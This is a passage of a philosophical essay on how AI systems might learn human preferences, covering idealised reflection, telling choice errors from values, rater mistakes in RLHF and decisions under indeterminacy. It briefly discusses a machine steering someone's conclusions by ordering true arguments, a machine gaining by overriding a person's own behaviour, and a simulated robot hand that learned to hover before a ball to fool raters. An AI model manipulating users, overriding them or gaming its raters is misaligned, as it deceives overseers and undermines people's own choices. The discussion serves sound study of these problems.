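1. Her final preference wouldn't depend on incidental features of how she learned the facts.
2. One person could take in everything she would need to compare.
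3. Some way of reflecting is the right one for her.
4. What she would want at the end is what she really wants now.

### The order and manner of learning

The philosopher Richard Brandt suggested that what is good is what people would want after vivid and repeated exposure to all the relevant facts. J. David Velleman replied in 1988 that the same facts can be presented vividly in many ways. Alice can learn about a lawyer's working hours from a number, a diary or a film, and each may move her differently even though all are accurate. Nothing in the facts determines which presentation is ideal. Showing her all of them doesn't help much, because she has to see them in some order, and the order may also affect what she wants.

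An invented example shows how much the order could matter. As before, law scores 8 for money and 4 for interest, philosophy scores 4 and 8, and Alice begins with a weight of 0.5 on money, so the two careers tie. Before choosing, she plans to spend a year in a law firm and a year in a philosophy department. This seems a reasonable way to reflect, whichever she does first. But people pick up values from those around them. Suppose that lawyers typically put a weight of 0.8 on money and philosophers 0.2, and that each year moves Alice halfway from her current weight to that of her colleagues.

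| Procedure | Weight after one year | Weight after two years | Law | Philosophy | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm first | 0.65 | 0.425 | 5.7 | 6.3 | Philosophy |
| Philosophy department first | 0.35 | 0.575 | 6.3 | 5.7 | Law |

In both cases, Alice makes no mistakes, nobody deceives her, and she ends up with the same information about the two careers. If she keeps alternating, her weight settles at 0.4 after each year of philosophy and 0.6 after each year of law, so the results of the two procedures end up slightly further apart than they were after two years.

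The result depends on how quickly old impressions fade. If the first year moves her halfway and the second only a third of the way, she finishes at 0.5 in either order. Whether people behave like this or as in the table is a question for psychology, and the answer probably varies by person and by topic. Velleman's point is therefore best taken as a warning that the convergence may not happen, rather than a proof that it never does.

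One could tell Alice about the effect and let her correct for it, which would be a third and perhaps better procedure. But to correct her weight, she has to decide what it would have been without the distortion, and both years taught her about the careers as well as changing her.

### Lives that no single person can compare

The careers were an easy case, because Alice could try both. A full account of what she wants would have to rank whole lives, and David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that no single viewpoint could do this fairly. Descriptions aren't enough, since part of what matters about a life is what it is like to live it. But if the idealised Alice tries the lives one after another, the earlier ones change how she experiences the later ones. Part of an Amish life is never having lived any other way, and a woman who remembers a decade in Manhattan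 can't find out what that is like. Alice could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end. But then she would have to weigh hundreds of lives at once as whoever she had become, and Sobel saw no reason to trust her verdict over that of someone who had just lived one of them.

Connie Rosati added a year later, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, that appreciating a life requires a certain character as well as information. A gregarious person cannot appreciate some of what a solitary scholar enjoys, and vice versa. Nobody can fully have both temperaments, and a being that did might be so unlike Alice that she would have no reason to care what it recommended.

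These arguments are strong against the idea of one complete ranking of lives, but much weaker against Railton's example of Lonnie, who needs to know about one glass of milk. Most of the choices an assistant would help with fall between these two cases. Alice, for example, can learn a good deal about law without becoming a person who could enjoy everything.

### Choosing how to reflect

Every version of the proposal must also specify which improvements count. Knowing more seems safe to include, but it is less clear whether the person should think alone or with others, for a week or ten thousand years, and with their present temperament or a calmer one. Carlsmith (2021) argues in *On the limits of idealized values* that different ways of idealising can lead to different values, and that nothing independent of the person's own attitudes makes one of them correct.

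Letting people choose how their preferences are idealised rules out some procedures, but it may not settle which of the others to use. Yudkowsky's definition allows for this choice by asking for our wishes to be extrapolated as we would wish. Alice would surely reject hypnosis, and she would rather not decide after a week without sleep. But she may have no view on whether to try law or philosophy first. If she forms one when somebody asks, it may depend on how they ask, which is the problem Sugden found in Kahneman's true self. We could ask what an idealised Alice would choose, but we would first need a procedure for idealising her.

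David Enoch's *Why Idealize?* (2005) asks why the answers a person would give under ideal conditions should have authority. People normally care about better conditions because these help them find out something that is already true. We trust a thermometer more when it is working properly, for example, because it then measures the temperature more accurately. Someone who thinks that Alice already has a hidden preference can likewise say that calm and full information help her discover it. This justification isn't available if her preference simply consists in what she would say under those conditions, and it is then unclear why those answers should have authority over the ones she ordinarily gives. A defender can reply that Alice herself cares about being calm and informed. That is probably true, but it makes the authority of those answers depend on her present attitudes, which don't settle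 every detail of what the ideal conditions are.

### Reflection that somebody else can steer

Stuart Armstrong, co-author of the theorem on planners and reward functions, raised a more practical worry in a 2019 research agenda on combining a person's preferences into a single function. He described human values as underdefined, changeable and open to manipulation. People have no answer ready for many questions, their answers can change considerably, and others can influence those changes.

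If the order in which Alice hears arguments affects her conclusion, that is a problem for any machine that is supposed to find out what she would think on reflection. Ten good arguments can be presented in 3,628,800 different orders. A machine that can predict her reactions can choose a conclusion and then present the arguments in an order that leads her to it, without ever telling her anything false. It might even steer her by accident, by choosing whichever order seemed clearest. Alice would sincerely endorse the result, so her endorsement would be poor evidence that the machine had found a preference she already had.

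Armstrong's own plan stays closer to people as they are by starting from the many partial preferences they already have, including preferences about how to resolve conflicts between the others. He aims for an adequate result instead of an ideal one. This leaves less room for manipulation, though somebody still has to decide how to combine these preferences.

### Partial convergence

Defenders of idealisation can accept much of this, because they don't need every reasonable procedure to agree about everything. In the invented example, Alice's weight on money always ends up between 0.4 and 0.6. Whichever year comes first, she prefers law to a banking job that scores 7 for money and 3 for interest, because law scores exactly 1 point higher at any weight. Reflection settles that question even though it leaves the choice between law and philosophy open.

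In Yudkowsky's proposal, the machine acts only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. He also wanted the machine to require less agreement to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. Lewis similarly conceded that, strictly speaking, nothing may meet all the demands people place on the word "value", but he thought that whatever comes close enough could have the name.

How many of Alice's preferences would survive every reasonable procedure depends on which procedures count as reasonable. The answer ranges from hardly any, if brainwashing counts, to all of them, if only one procedure does. This is less of a problem than it may seem, because everyone agrees that brainwashing is not a way to find out what Alice wants, and most disputes about borderline methods will affect only questions that were already close. Nobody can run these procedures on a real person, so we can only guess which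 preferences would survive. Her preference not to be poisoned surely would, and most of what she would call obvious probably would too. Her preferences about how to spend her working life may not.

On questions outside it, Carlsmith thinks people can't keep trying forever to match a self they would become under ideal conditions, and that at some point they have to create themselves, often in the here and now. If he is right, Alice could know everything about both careers and herself and still have a decision to make.

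## Whether separating error from value is itself a value judgment

Until Alice makes that decision, an assistant has only her everyday choices to learn from, and some will be mistakes. Every method so far for working out what she wants has needed someone to identify the mistakes. Evans and colleagues' program treated the pull of a nearby doughnut shop as temptation, and Wentworth and Lorell treated a drug rush as interference. If identifying mistakes requires a view about how people ought to choose, then a machine intended to learn a psychological fact will partly learn its designers' values.

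The argument for this conclusion runs as follows:

1. People sometimes choose against their own preferences, so a machine that learns preferences from behaviour has to treat some behaviour as error.
2. Neither people's behaviour nor the facts about their brains determine which behaviour is error.
3. What fills the gap is a standard of how people ought to choose.
4. To adopt a standard of how people ought to choose is to make an evaluative judgment.
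5. The preferences that the machine learns therefore rest partly on an evaluative judgment.

Premise 1 is hard to deny. A machine that treats nothing as error makes the same assumption as the greedy planner, which implies that Lee Sedol wanted to play his losing moves. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem establishes the part of premise 2 about behaviour. The part about the brain is less secure, because researchers have shown only that the brain signals they have found so far don't settle the matter, not that no signal could. Premises 3 and 4 are the easiest to get wrong.

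### Assumptions that observation cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann define a "normative assumption" as a key assumption about the planner or the reward function that nobody can deduce from observation, and that lets an algorithm concentrate on sensible ways of dividing a person's behaviour between the two. They describe their theorem as an instance of David Hume's is-ought problem, with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". Hume argued in the eighteenth century that a description of how things are never implies a conclusion about how they ought to be, unless it is combined with a premise about what ought to be.

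The comparison is loose, because the claim that Alice prefers fruit is itself a claim about how things are. Her reward function bears on what a machine ought to do only once somebody has decided that the machine should serve her. The theorem shows that facts about what she does don't settle what she wants, but gaps between one kind of fact and another are common in science. Reading a temperature off a column of mercury requires an assumption about how mercury expands, and that assumption isn't a value judgment. Anyone who believes that Alice has a definite inner preference can likewise treat an assumption about her planner as factual. "She took the cake by mistake" would then mean only that she preferred fruit and took cake, which is true or false regardless of what anyone values.

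So premise 3 doesn't follow from premise 2 without the further claim that no inner fact makes one account of a person's mistakes true. That claim is implausible for Kasparov, who surely did want to win. It is much more plausible for Alice, who eats cake every evening and regrets it every morning, since nothing found so far in the brain settles whether the eating or the regret is the mistake.

People routinely judge whether someone's behaviour reflects an error or a want, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this agreement that people must share normative assumptions, because the theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines. But these judgments vary between cultures and from one occasion to the next, so a machine that copied them would have to copy a particular person's judgments on a particular occasion.

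Biology might offer another way to draw the line. A heart that stops pumping has gone wrong, because natural selection shaped hearts to pump, and perhaps a choice goes wrong in the same sense when it defeats the purpose for which the mental mechanism behind it evolved. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a related idea, that many biases were the best use of limited brainpower in our ancestors' environments. They object that it would be extremely hard to apply, and that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's, which they certainly aren't. A couple who use contraception, for example, act against evolution's goal without making a mistake.

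### From a lost game to a coffee mug

Some errors are much less controversial than others.

| Case | Is there a mistake? | Which choice is it? |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol plays a losing move | Yes, and he would agree | The move |
| Lonnie longs for milk, not knowing it will make him feel worse | Yes | Drinking the milk |
| A household pays more than it needs to for the same electricity | Yes | The dearer tariff |
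| People ask more for a mug they own than they would give up to get one | Most people think so | Unclear |
| Alice plans to wait a day for $110, then takes $100 when the time comes | Disputed | The plan or the change of mind |
| Someone's choices between gambles break an axiom of decision theory | Disputed | Any of the choices involved |

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) give the electricity example in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, and they accept that choosing the more expensive tariff is a mistake. The suppliers sell exactly the same product, so the tariffs can be ranked objectively by price, and nobody needs to know what the customer is thinking to see that one is worse.

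Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler gave some students a coffee mug and asked whether they would sell it back at various prices. They asked other students to choose between a mug and each of the same sums. Both groups had the same options, a mug or money, but the median value was $7.12 for the sellers and $3.12 for the choosers. Infante and colleagues agree that being told the mug is already yours is a poor reason to value it at more than twice as much, but this doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

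Calling the gap between the prices an error is one judgment, and choosing which price to correct is another. The first already goes beyond what behaviour shows. Armstrong asks in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* what justifies our certainty that anchoring is a bias, when it could be an odd reward function. A student might truly care more about wine after writing down a high number. We reject this explanation because that would be such a strange thing to care about. But an assistant with an offer of $5 for Alice's mug must also decide which price to correct, and agreeing that people are biased doesn't settle that.

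A field experiment by Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen has the same structure. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later, and were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most of them were probably hungrier. Their hunger when they chose had no bearing on how hungry they would be in a week. But Infante and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether an apple or a Mars bar is the more rational choice. Asking which snack would make people happier doesn't obviously help, because people's judgments of their own happiness also depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

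Even the first judgment is disputed in the case of impatience. On day 30 Alice knows exactly what she gives up by taking $100 instead of waiting for $110, so she has no false belief to correct. Someone who calls her choice a mistake favors the preference she had when she made the plan over the one she has when she must wait, and someone who calls the plan naive does the reverse.

### How economists handle mistakes

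Economists have been arguing about the line between error and value for some twenty years, because they usually judge a policy by whether it gives people what they prefer. Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin argued in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007) that choices can reveal mistakes as well as preferences. Suppose a fair coin has landed tails three times in a row, and Alice can bet on the next toss for free. She wins $10 for a correct bet on tails or $9 for a correct bet on heads. She bets on heads. If she likes money and doesn't care how coins land, she must mistakenly think that heads is now more likely than tails.

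The inference depends on Alice having no fondness for heads, which is a factual assumption that could be false. Most of us would make it without asking her, partly because few people have such a fondness and partly because it would be a silly one to have. Only the second reason is a value judgment, and the first is enough in this case.

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to get by without a theory of mistakes in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). On their definition, x is better than y for a person if the person never picks y when x is also available, whatever the circumstances. In symbols,

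x P* y if and only if y ∉ C(X, d) for every X that contains both x and y, and every d

where X is the set of options on offer, d is the circumstances, such as the wording or the time of day, and C(X, d) is what the person would pick. Alice picks law after talking about salaries and philosophy after talking about Monday mornings, so neither career is better than the other. If she never picks banking when she could have law, law is better than banking. Nobody has had to decide which conversation distorted her judgment.

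However, a single mistake can change what this definition counts as better. If a badly printed form led Alice to tick the box for banking just once, law would no longer count as better for her than banking. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the economist discard choices when there is evidence that the person misunderstood the options. The misprinted form is an easy case, but choices made under the influence of hunger, haste or a persuasive advertisement are harder, and an economist who discards them is drawing the line between error and value after all.

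Many behavioural economists try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on without mistakes. Infante and colleagues follow Hausman in calling this preference purification. They object that it pictures a human being as a rational agent inside a psychological shell. In this picture, distraction and temptation come from the shell, while the agent has consistent preferences that nobody has explained. Their main targets are Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", small changes in how options appear that steer people without forbidding anything. Sunstein and Thaler count a decision as bad if the person wouldn't have made it with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

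These conditions depend on values to different degrees. A person who lacks information is missing something that exists independently of anyone's values. But we can't say that Alice has lost self-control until we know which of her desires she should act on. Attention is somewhere in between. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, cafeteria customers choose whatever food is most prominent on the counter. In *‘On the Econ within’*, their reply to Hausman, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that psychologists can explain this completely by how attention changes the weight people give to taste or health, without calling any distribution of attention correct.

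They conclude that there is no general reason to expect purified preferences to exist. That seems right as a warning, but it doesn't show that such preferences never exist. Lee Sedol's bad moves were errors even if a psychologist can fully explain them by which lines of play he examined, without using the word "error".

### What the axioms leave open

Consistency looks like a standard that nobody could accuse of favouring one way of life over another. The economist Maurice Allais tested it on Leonard Savage over lunch at a conference in Paris in 1952, with two choices between gambles. Savage later described the gambles as tickets in a lottery with a hundred numbers:

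| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. Savage did too, which broke an axiom of his own theory. Let winning nothing be worth 0, $2,500,000 be worth 1 and $500,000 be worth a. Someone who maximises expected reward prefers Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 if a > 0.1 + 0.89a, which simplifies to 0.11a > 0.1. They prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 under the same condition. No value of a fits both popular choices, so a robot that assumes people maximise expected reward has to treat at least one of them as an error.

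Savage noticed that the tickets from 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble he takes in each pair, and that the remaining tickets offer the same choice both times. He came to prefer Gamble 3 to Gamble 4 and wrote that he had "corrected an error", although he still felt drawn to his original answers. But he could have satisfied the axiom equally well by switching from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden (2020), in *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, make the same point about someone who picks x over y, y over z and z over x. To be consistent, the person has to change at least one of these preferences, but the cycle doesn't show which. An economist who wants to undo somebody else's error has to find a fault in how a particular preference came about. Dietrich and colleagues think Savage's way of correcting himself makes sense but gives no support to people who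 want to correct others.

Someone could also deny that there was an error. A person who takes Gamble 2 and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain fortune, whereas a person who takes Gamble 4 and loses would probably have lost anyway. If the first outcome is worse than the second, the table is misleading because it lists both as "$0".

John Broome showed in the early 1990s, most fully in *Weighing Goods* (1991), that this move threatens to empty even transitivity of content. His example is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would then be cowardly. His preferences seem to go round in a circle. Maurice can reply that staying at home instead of seeing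 Rome is one thing, and staying at home out of fear is another. With four options instead of three, his ranking is perfectly transitive:

home when the alternative was Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home when the alternative was mountaineering

Anyone can defend any cycle like this by including in each option's description whatever the person turned down for it. If this were always allowed, transitivity would rule out nothing. Broome argued that to give transitivity content, we need what he called rational requirements of indifference. Some differences between outcomes don't justify preferring one to the other, and outcomes that differ only in those ways have to count as the same. Avoiding cowardice may well be a good enough reason to treat the two ways of staying at home differently, but an option's position on a list isn't. A charge of inconsistency therefore relies on a view about which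 differences may rationally matter.

Maurice could perhaps decide for himself whether the two ways of staying at home differ. If he really minds being a coward, they differ for him, and no outside standard of rationality is needed. This seems a fair reply to the idea that only an objective standard can settle the question. It doesn't help an observer much, though, because each way of staying at home exists only alongside its own alternative, so nobody can offer Maurice a choice between the two. The observer has to ask him what he minds and then decide whether to believe him.

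### Letting people judge their own mistakes

Sunstein and Thaler say that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". The same idea is the best reply to the argument that separating error from value is itself a value judgment. Whether Alice regards one of her choices as a mistake is a fact about Alice, and a machine that follows her judgment doesn't need a separate standard for how people ought to choose.

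Hausman defends something like this with the example of Joe, who takes cake in the cafeteria when it is prominently displayed. According to Infante and colleagues, Hausman replies that Joe is generally concerned about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks this is enough to show that health matters more to Joe than sweets do, and that we don't need to assume an inner agent to say so.

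Infante and colleagues fill in the story differently. Their Joe also believes that small pleasures matter, and that a person can be too much of a slave to his resolutions. In front of the mirror, when he isn't hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake, he would have regretted having to eat fruit. Someone who treats only the regret at the mirror as evidence has already decided which of Joe's regrets to trust. Some people's regrets are surely consistent, so the example doesn't refute Hausman, but it shows that a regret is one more piece of behaviour to interpret. This is to be expected, because the policy in Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem already includes everything a person would say about their own choices.

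Researchers have tested how people judge their own inconsistencies. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people a version of Allais's problem, had each person read an argument for the answer they hadn't given, and then asked them to choose again. Most still violated Savage's axiom. The group was small and the stakes were imaginary, but Bayle, Dubois and Varaine note in *Reconsidering mistakes* (2026) that violations also persisted in a similar 2024 test by Humphrey and Kruse, even after people had read an argument for the axiom.

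In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) first showed 110 people, mostly students, a series of abstract rules and asked, for each rule, whether they wanted it applied automatically to their choices. Someone who adopted transitivity, and had picked A over B and B over C, would receive A without being asked to choose between A and C. About 85 per cent adopted each of six standard axioms. Only about 10 per cent adopted rules that reversed them, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, you get C over A", so people weren't just agreeing with whatever they saw. The participants then chose between real gambles designed to make them break the axioms. Finally, they were shown each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule or leave both unchanged.

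| Axiom | What it requires | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the axiom | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | The same question gets the same answer | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | Removing an option you didn't pick doesn't change your pick | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | Preferences carry over from one comparison to the next | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Branch independence | Replacing a part that both gambles share doesn't change your pick | 55% | 0% | 41% |
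| Independence | Mixing both gambles with the same third gamble doesn't change your pick | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | A gamble with better odds of beating any given sum wins | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six | | 47% | 13% | 37% |

(In the remaining cases, people did both or made changes that still broke the rule.)

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations of the axioms as mistakes. This is a reasonable reading of the overall figures. When people resolved a conflict, they usually sided with the axiom, and they were much less likely to side with the reversed rules.

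The figures for single axioms are less encouraging. People corrected only 29 per cent of their violations of dominance, although it was the most popular of the six rules and ought to be the easiest case, since violating it means picking a gamble that is worse in every respect. They probably hadn't understood what was wrong with their choices, even with an explanation on the screen. Tiredness may also have mattered. In another version of the experiment, where people had to pay a dollar to turn a rule down, they left 33 per cent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last. So a choice that people decline to correct may still be a mistake by their own standards.

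The evidence is weakest for independence, the axiom that most directly concerns Allais's problem. When Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test online with 500 people, participants changed their choices to fit independence in 31 per cent of conflicts, and to fit the reversed rule in the same share. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the axiom, while those who scored above average did each about equally often.

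Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time, allowing for many of the answers coming from the same people. They found that people favoured the real axiom over its reverse only for transitivity and irrelevant alternatives. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for irrelevant alternatives, with a smaller effect. For some of the other axioms, there are too few data to conclude much. For example, people broke the reversed version of consistency only seven times, which is too few to compare meaningfully with the 79 per cent who corrected themselves. Still, the 2022 paper doesn't justify the general claim that people regard breaking the axioms as a mistake, although nearly two-thirds of the 86 papers that Bayle and colleagues examined cite it for that claim or a similar one.

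These experiments support a limited version of the reply. When Alice sees that she picked A over B on Monday and B over A on Tuesday, and says that Tuesday was a slip, a machine that treats Tuesday's choice as a mistake isn't imposing anything on her. But somebody has to choose how to show her the conflict. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) points out that both main experimental approaches involve some form of education or "preaching". Nielsen and Rehbeck also assume that people's revised choices reveal more of what they want than the originals do, because people have more information by then. That is plausible for gambles on a computer screen, but not for Joe, who is no better informed at the mirror.

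### Which kind of "ought" the argument needs

People who deny that there are moral facts can use assistance games because the games seem to need none. How far premise 3 threatens this depends on the kind of standard it involves. There are at least three candidates:

- Epistemic norms are standards for forming beliefs, such as not expecting a coin to make up for earlier tosses.
- Constitutive norms are standards that something has to meet to count as a certain kind of thing at all. A move that breaks the rules for castling isn't castling, and on Davidson's view a state that never leads anyone towards a thing isn't a desire for it.
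- Moral and prudential norms are standards for how to treat others and for how to live well oneself.

Epistemic norms are enough to identify the clearest mistakes. Lonnie, for example, wrongly believes that milk will help him. Once we know his goal, we need only the facts about milk to identify his mistake, and wanting a machine to get such facts right is hardly a judgment about how he should live. Constitutive norms rule out the backwards Kasparov. They may also explain why we don't say that anyone values wine according to their social security number, though they don't determine the right price for the wine.

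Neither kind settles Joe's case. He believes nothing false about cake, and he has desires by anyone's definition both at the mirror and in the cafeteria. The remaining question, whether he would do better to enjoy himself or to stick to his resolution, is prudential. The same goes for Alice's $100, and probably for Allais's gambles, where people dispute whether a sensible person may care about having thrown away a guaranteed fortune.

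So the argument works for the contested cases but not the easy ones. Even in the contested cases, it doesn't follow that the machine depends on moral facts. A designer who sides with Joe at the mirror is making a prudential judgment, and can do so whether or not anything makes that judgment correct. But the designer can't then claim to have discovered that Joe preferred fruit.

Where the designer draws the line between error and value also determines what counts as helping. Armstrong and Mindermann work through this in an appendix. Suppose a machine has settled on a reward function for Alice and estimates that her own habits achieve 0.7 of the maximum possible reward. If it could turn her into a perfect maximiser of that function, it would gain the other 0.3. The more of her behaviour its designers class as error, the more it has to gain by taking over. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding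 people's preferences as putting them in situations where their own behaviour serves those preferences badly. This definition covers manipulative advertisements, but it also covers a machine that leaves Alice to follow her own habits, because it doesn't treat leaving her alone as the default. They acknowledge that the definition doesn't yet capture ideas such as self-determination.

### Raters who misjudge what they see

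Designers of RLHF systems also have to separate error from value, since the people who rate an AI's behaviour may misunderstand what it did. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters saw a video of the hand merely in front of the ball, thought it had succeeded and rated it well, so the robot learned to hover there instead of grasping the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to credit each rating to what the rater believed had happened. In their model, a person judges behaviour by its features. The true value of a stretch of behaviour ξ, and the rating a person gives after an observation o of it, are

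G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω)  and  rating(o) = Σ ε(o, ω) R(ω)

where the sums run over the features ω, λ is how strongly each feature is really present, ε is how strongly the rater believes it is present, and R is how much the rater likes it. Suppose a rater values a firm grasp at 10 and smooth movement at 2. A video shows the hand moving smoothly in front of the ball, which is worth 2 to her, but she thinks it has grasped the ball and rates it 12. A system that knows what she believed can work out that she values grasping.

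It could equally explain the 12 by supposing that she saw the scene correctly and values hands in front of balls at 10. Lang and Forré exclude this by assumption. In their basic model, the system knows everything about how the person produces ratings except R, and R is a fixed function. They recognise that nobody could specify a real person's beliefs so exactly, and suggest using large AI models to build a looser model that is still flexible enough to represent the person's values. The looser model still treats whatever goes into ε as open to error and whatever goes into R as what the person wants. The basic model also cannot account for the PRISM participant who scored replies to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100, unless that person's beliefs about the greeting kept changing.

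*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) considers a different false belief, about how capable the AI will be after training. Its example is a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. A rater who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road, and training on that preference could send a less capable car over the edge. In the paper's study, changing human raters' beliefs about an AI's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred.

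Dandekar and colleagues also define a "normative" belief for raters, which is whichever belief leads to the trained system that earns the most reward. For a simplified setting, they prove that if the rater's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by δ, the trained system loses at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount on later rewards. With δ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 10. The theorem assumes a "ground-truth" function that measures reward. The only "ought" in the theory is therefore instrumental, since raters ought to believe whatever best serves that function. Dandekar and colleagues don't have to ask whether a rater's values might be confused or unsettled, because they stipulate that all the errors are in the beliefs.

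Researchers can check a stipulation about what counts as error, at least when the error is a false belief. Suppose a quick arrival is worth 10, a slow one 6, and a crash −100. One rater thinks the car has a 5 per cent chance of crashing on the cliff road, which is the quicker route. She values that road at 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, so she prefers the long road. Another rater also prefers the long road, but he is certain the car won't crash. He hates cliffs so much that the cliff road is worth only 5 to him. If both learn that the car never crashes, she will switch to the cliff road and he won't. Information of this kind wouldn't show whether a third rater, who loves the view from the cliff road on holiday and dreads it on the way to work, is making a mistake on either day.

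## What an AI could be uncertain about if there is no single answer

A self-driving car that belongs to the third rater still has to choose a road. If two reward functions describe her equally well, there is no single true one for the car's probabilities to be about, as there normally would be. The car can be sure that she doesn't want to go over the cliff, because both reward functions rank that last. Its uncertainty needs another meaning only for the choice between the two roads.

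### Low confidence in both answers

Hartry Field (2000) argues in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* that some questions have no answer. His example is what people before Newton meant by "heavier than". They didn't distinguish mass from weight, which are almost exactly proportional near the Earth's surface. A rock on the moon can have more mass than a rock on Earth and still weigh less. Field thinks no fact determines whether the moon rock was "heavier" in their sense, and that it would be misguided even to speculate about it.

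He proposes that a person's degrees of belief should reflect this. Normally, confidence in a claim and confidence in its denial add up to 1. On Field's account, they fall short of 1 by the probability that the matter is indeterminate. In symbols,

Q(A) = P(DA)

where DA means "it is determinate that A", Q is the person's degree of belief, and P is an ordinary probability function that serves only as a tool for the calculation. Suppose a robot's P gives 0.3 to Alice determinately preferring law to philosophy, 0.2 to her determinately not preferring it, and 0.5 to neither. The robot is then 0.3 confident that she prefers law and 0.2 confident that she doesn't. It remains certain that she either does or doesn't, so it breaks no law of logic.

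This distinguishes two robots that would have the same confidence levels under ordinary probability. One has never met Alice and is 0.5 confident in each possible answer. The other knows everything about her, has concluded that the question has no answer, and has zero confidence in each.

The difficulty comes when the robot has to act. Suppose Alice is the human in the office-supplies game, θ is either 0.3 or 0.7, and the robot has 0.3 confidence in the higher value and 0.2 in the lower. Calculating expected reward requires weights that add up to 1, but these add up to 0.5. Field mentions that one could write such a state as an interval, which here would run from 0.3 to 0.8 for the higher value. The expected reward is then between 37.8 and 55.8 for ninety paperclips, between 34.2 and 52.2 for ninety staples, and exactly 50 for fifty of each. No batch is best across the whole interval, so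 the robot needs a further rule to choose one.

Santorio and Williams (2022), in *Indeterminacy and Triviality*, call Field's view rejectionism and describe it as a minority position. Some philosophers hold that it is indeterminate today whether someone will catch this afternoon's train. A passenger who agrees should be unsure about catching it, and it would be absurd for them to completely reject the idea that they will.

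But Santorio and Williams also show that rejectionism is hard to avoid. They start from the plausible principle that anyone who is certain of a claim should also be certain that it is determinate. If the robot learns that Alice prefers law, it becomes certain that she does and so, by the principle, certain that she determinately does. Under the usual rules for updating probabilities, its earlier confidence that she determinately prefers law must then have been at least as high as its earlier confidence that she prefers law. If it was sure that the matter was indeterminate, it had zero confidence that she determinately prefers law, so it must also have had zero confidence that she prefers law. Anyone who wants the robot to have middling confidence instead has to give up either the principle or one of the usual rules, and Santorio and Williams leave open which.

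### Ordinary probabilities with a different meaning

The rival view keeps ordinary probabilities. On one version, claims can be true to a degree, and confidence in a claim should match its degree of truth. If seven-tenths of the acceptable ways of making Alice's wants precise rank law first, the robot should be 0.7 confident that she prefers law. The calculations in the assistance game then work as before.

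The value of asking depends on whether θ has a single true value. If θ is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7, the robot's best batch is fifty of each item, which yields 50. If it can find out θ first, it makes ninety of the item Alice values more and gets 63, so asking is worth 13. But if the odds are equal only because both values describe Alice equally well, she has no hidden value to report. A robot that still expects to gain 13 will accept up to 13 points' worth of delay and annoyance to ask her.

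The safety argument has the same weakness. Where reaching for the off switch gives the robot no information about θ, designers would need some other reason for it to defer. The argument still holds wherever Alice has a settled preference, which surely covers most situations in which anyone would reach for the switch.

### Choosing when the facts run out

Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, asks how someone should act when the decision depends on a question that has no answer. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha, a man who cares only about himself, is about to enter a machine that will disrupt him so severely that it is indeterminate whether the man who comes out, Omega, is still Alpha. A broker offers Alpha a deal in which he gives up $100, which he would otherwise spend on a party, and Omega receives thousands.

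| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha isn't Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | +100 | −100 |
| Refuse | +10 | −90 |

If the machine simply had a 50 per cent chance of killing Alpha, investing would be worth 0 on average and refusing −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, Williams treats each column as a sharpening, one acceptable way of making "the same person" precise, and doesn't average them. A rule called Caprice permits any choice that is best on at least one sharpening, so Alpha may invest or refuse. A second rule, Randomize, has him choose at random, with the odds of each choice matching the share of sharpenings on which it is best.

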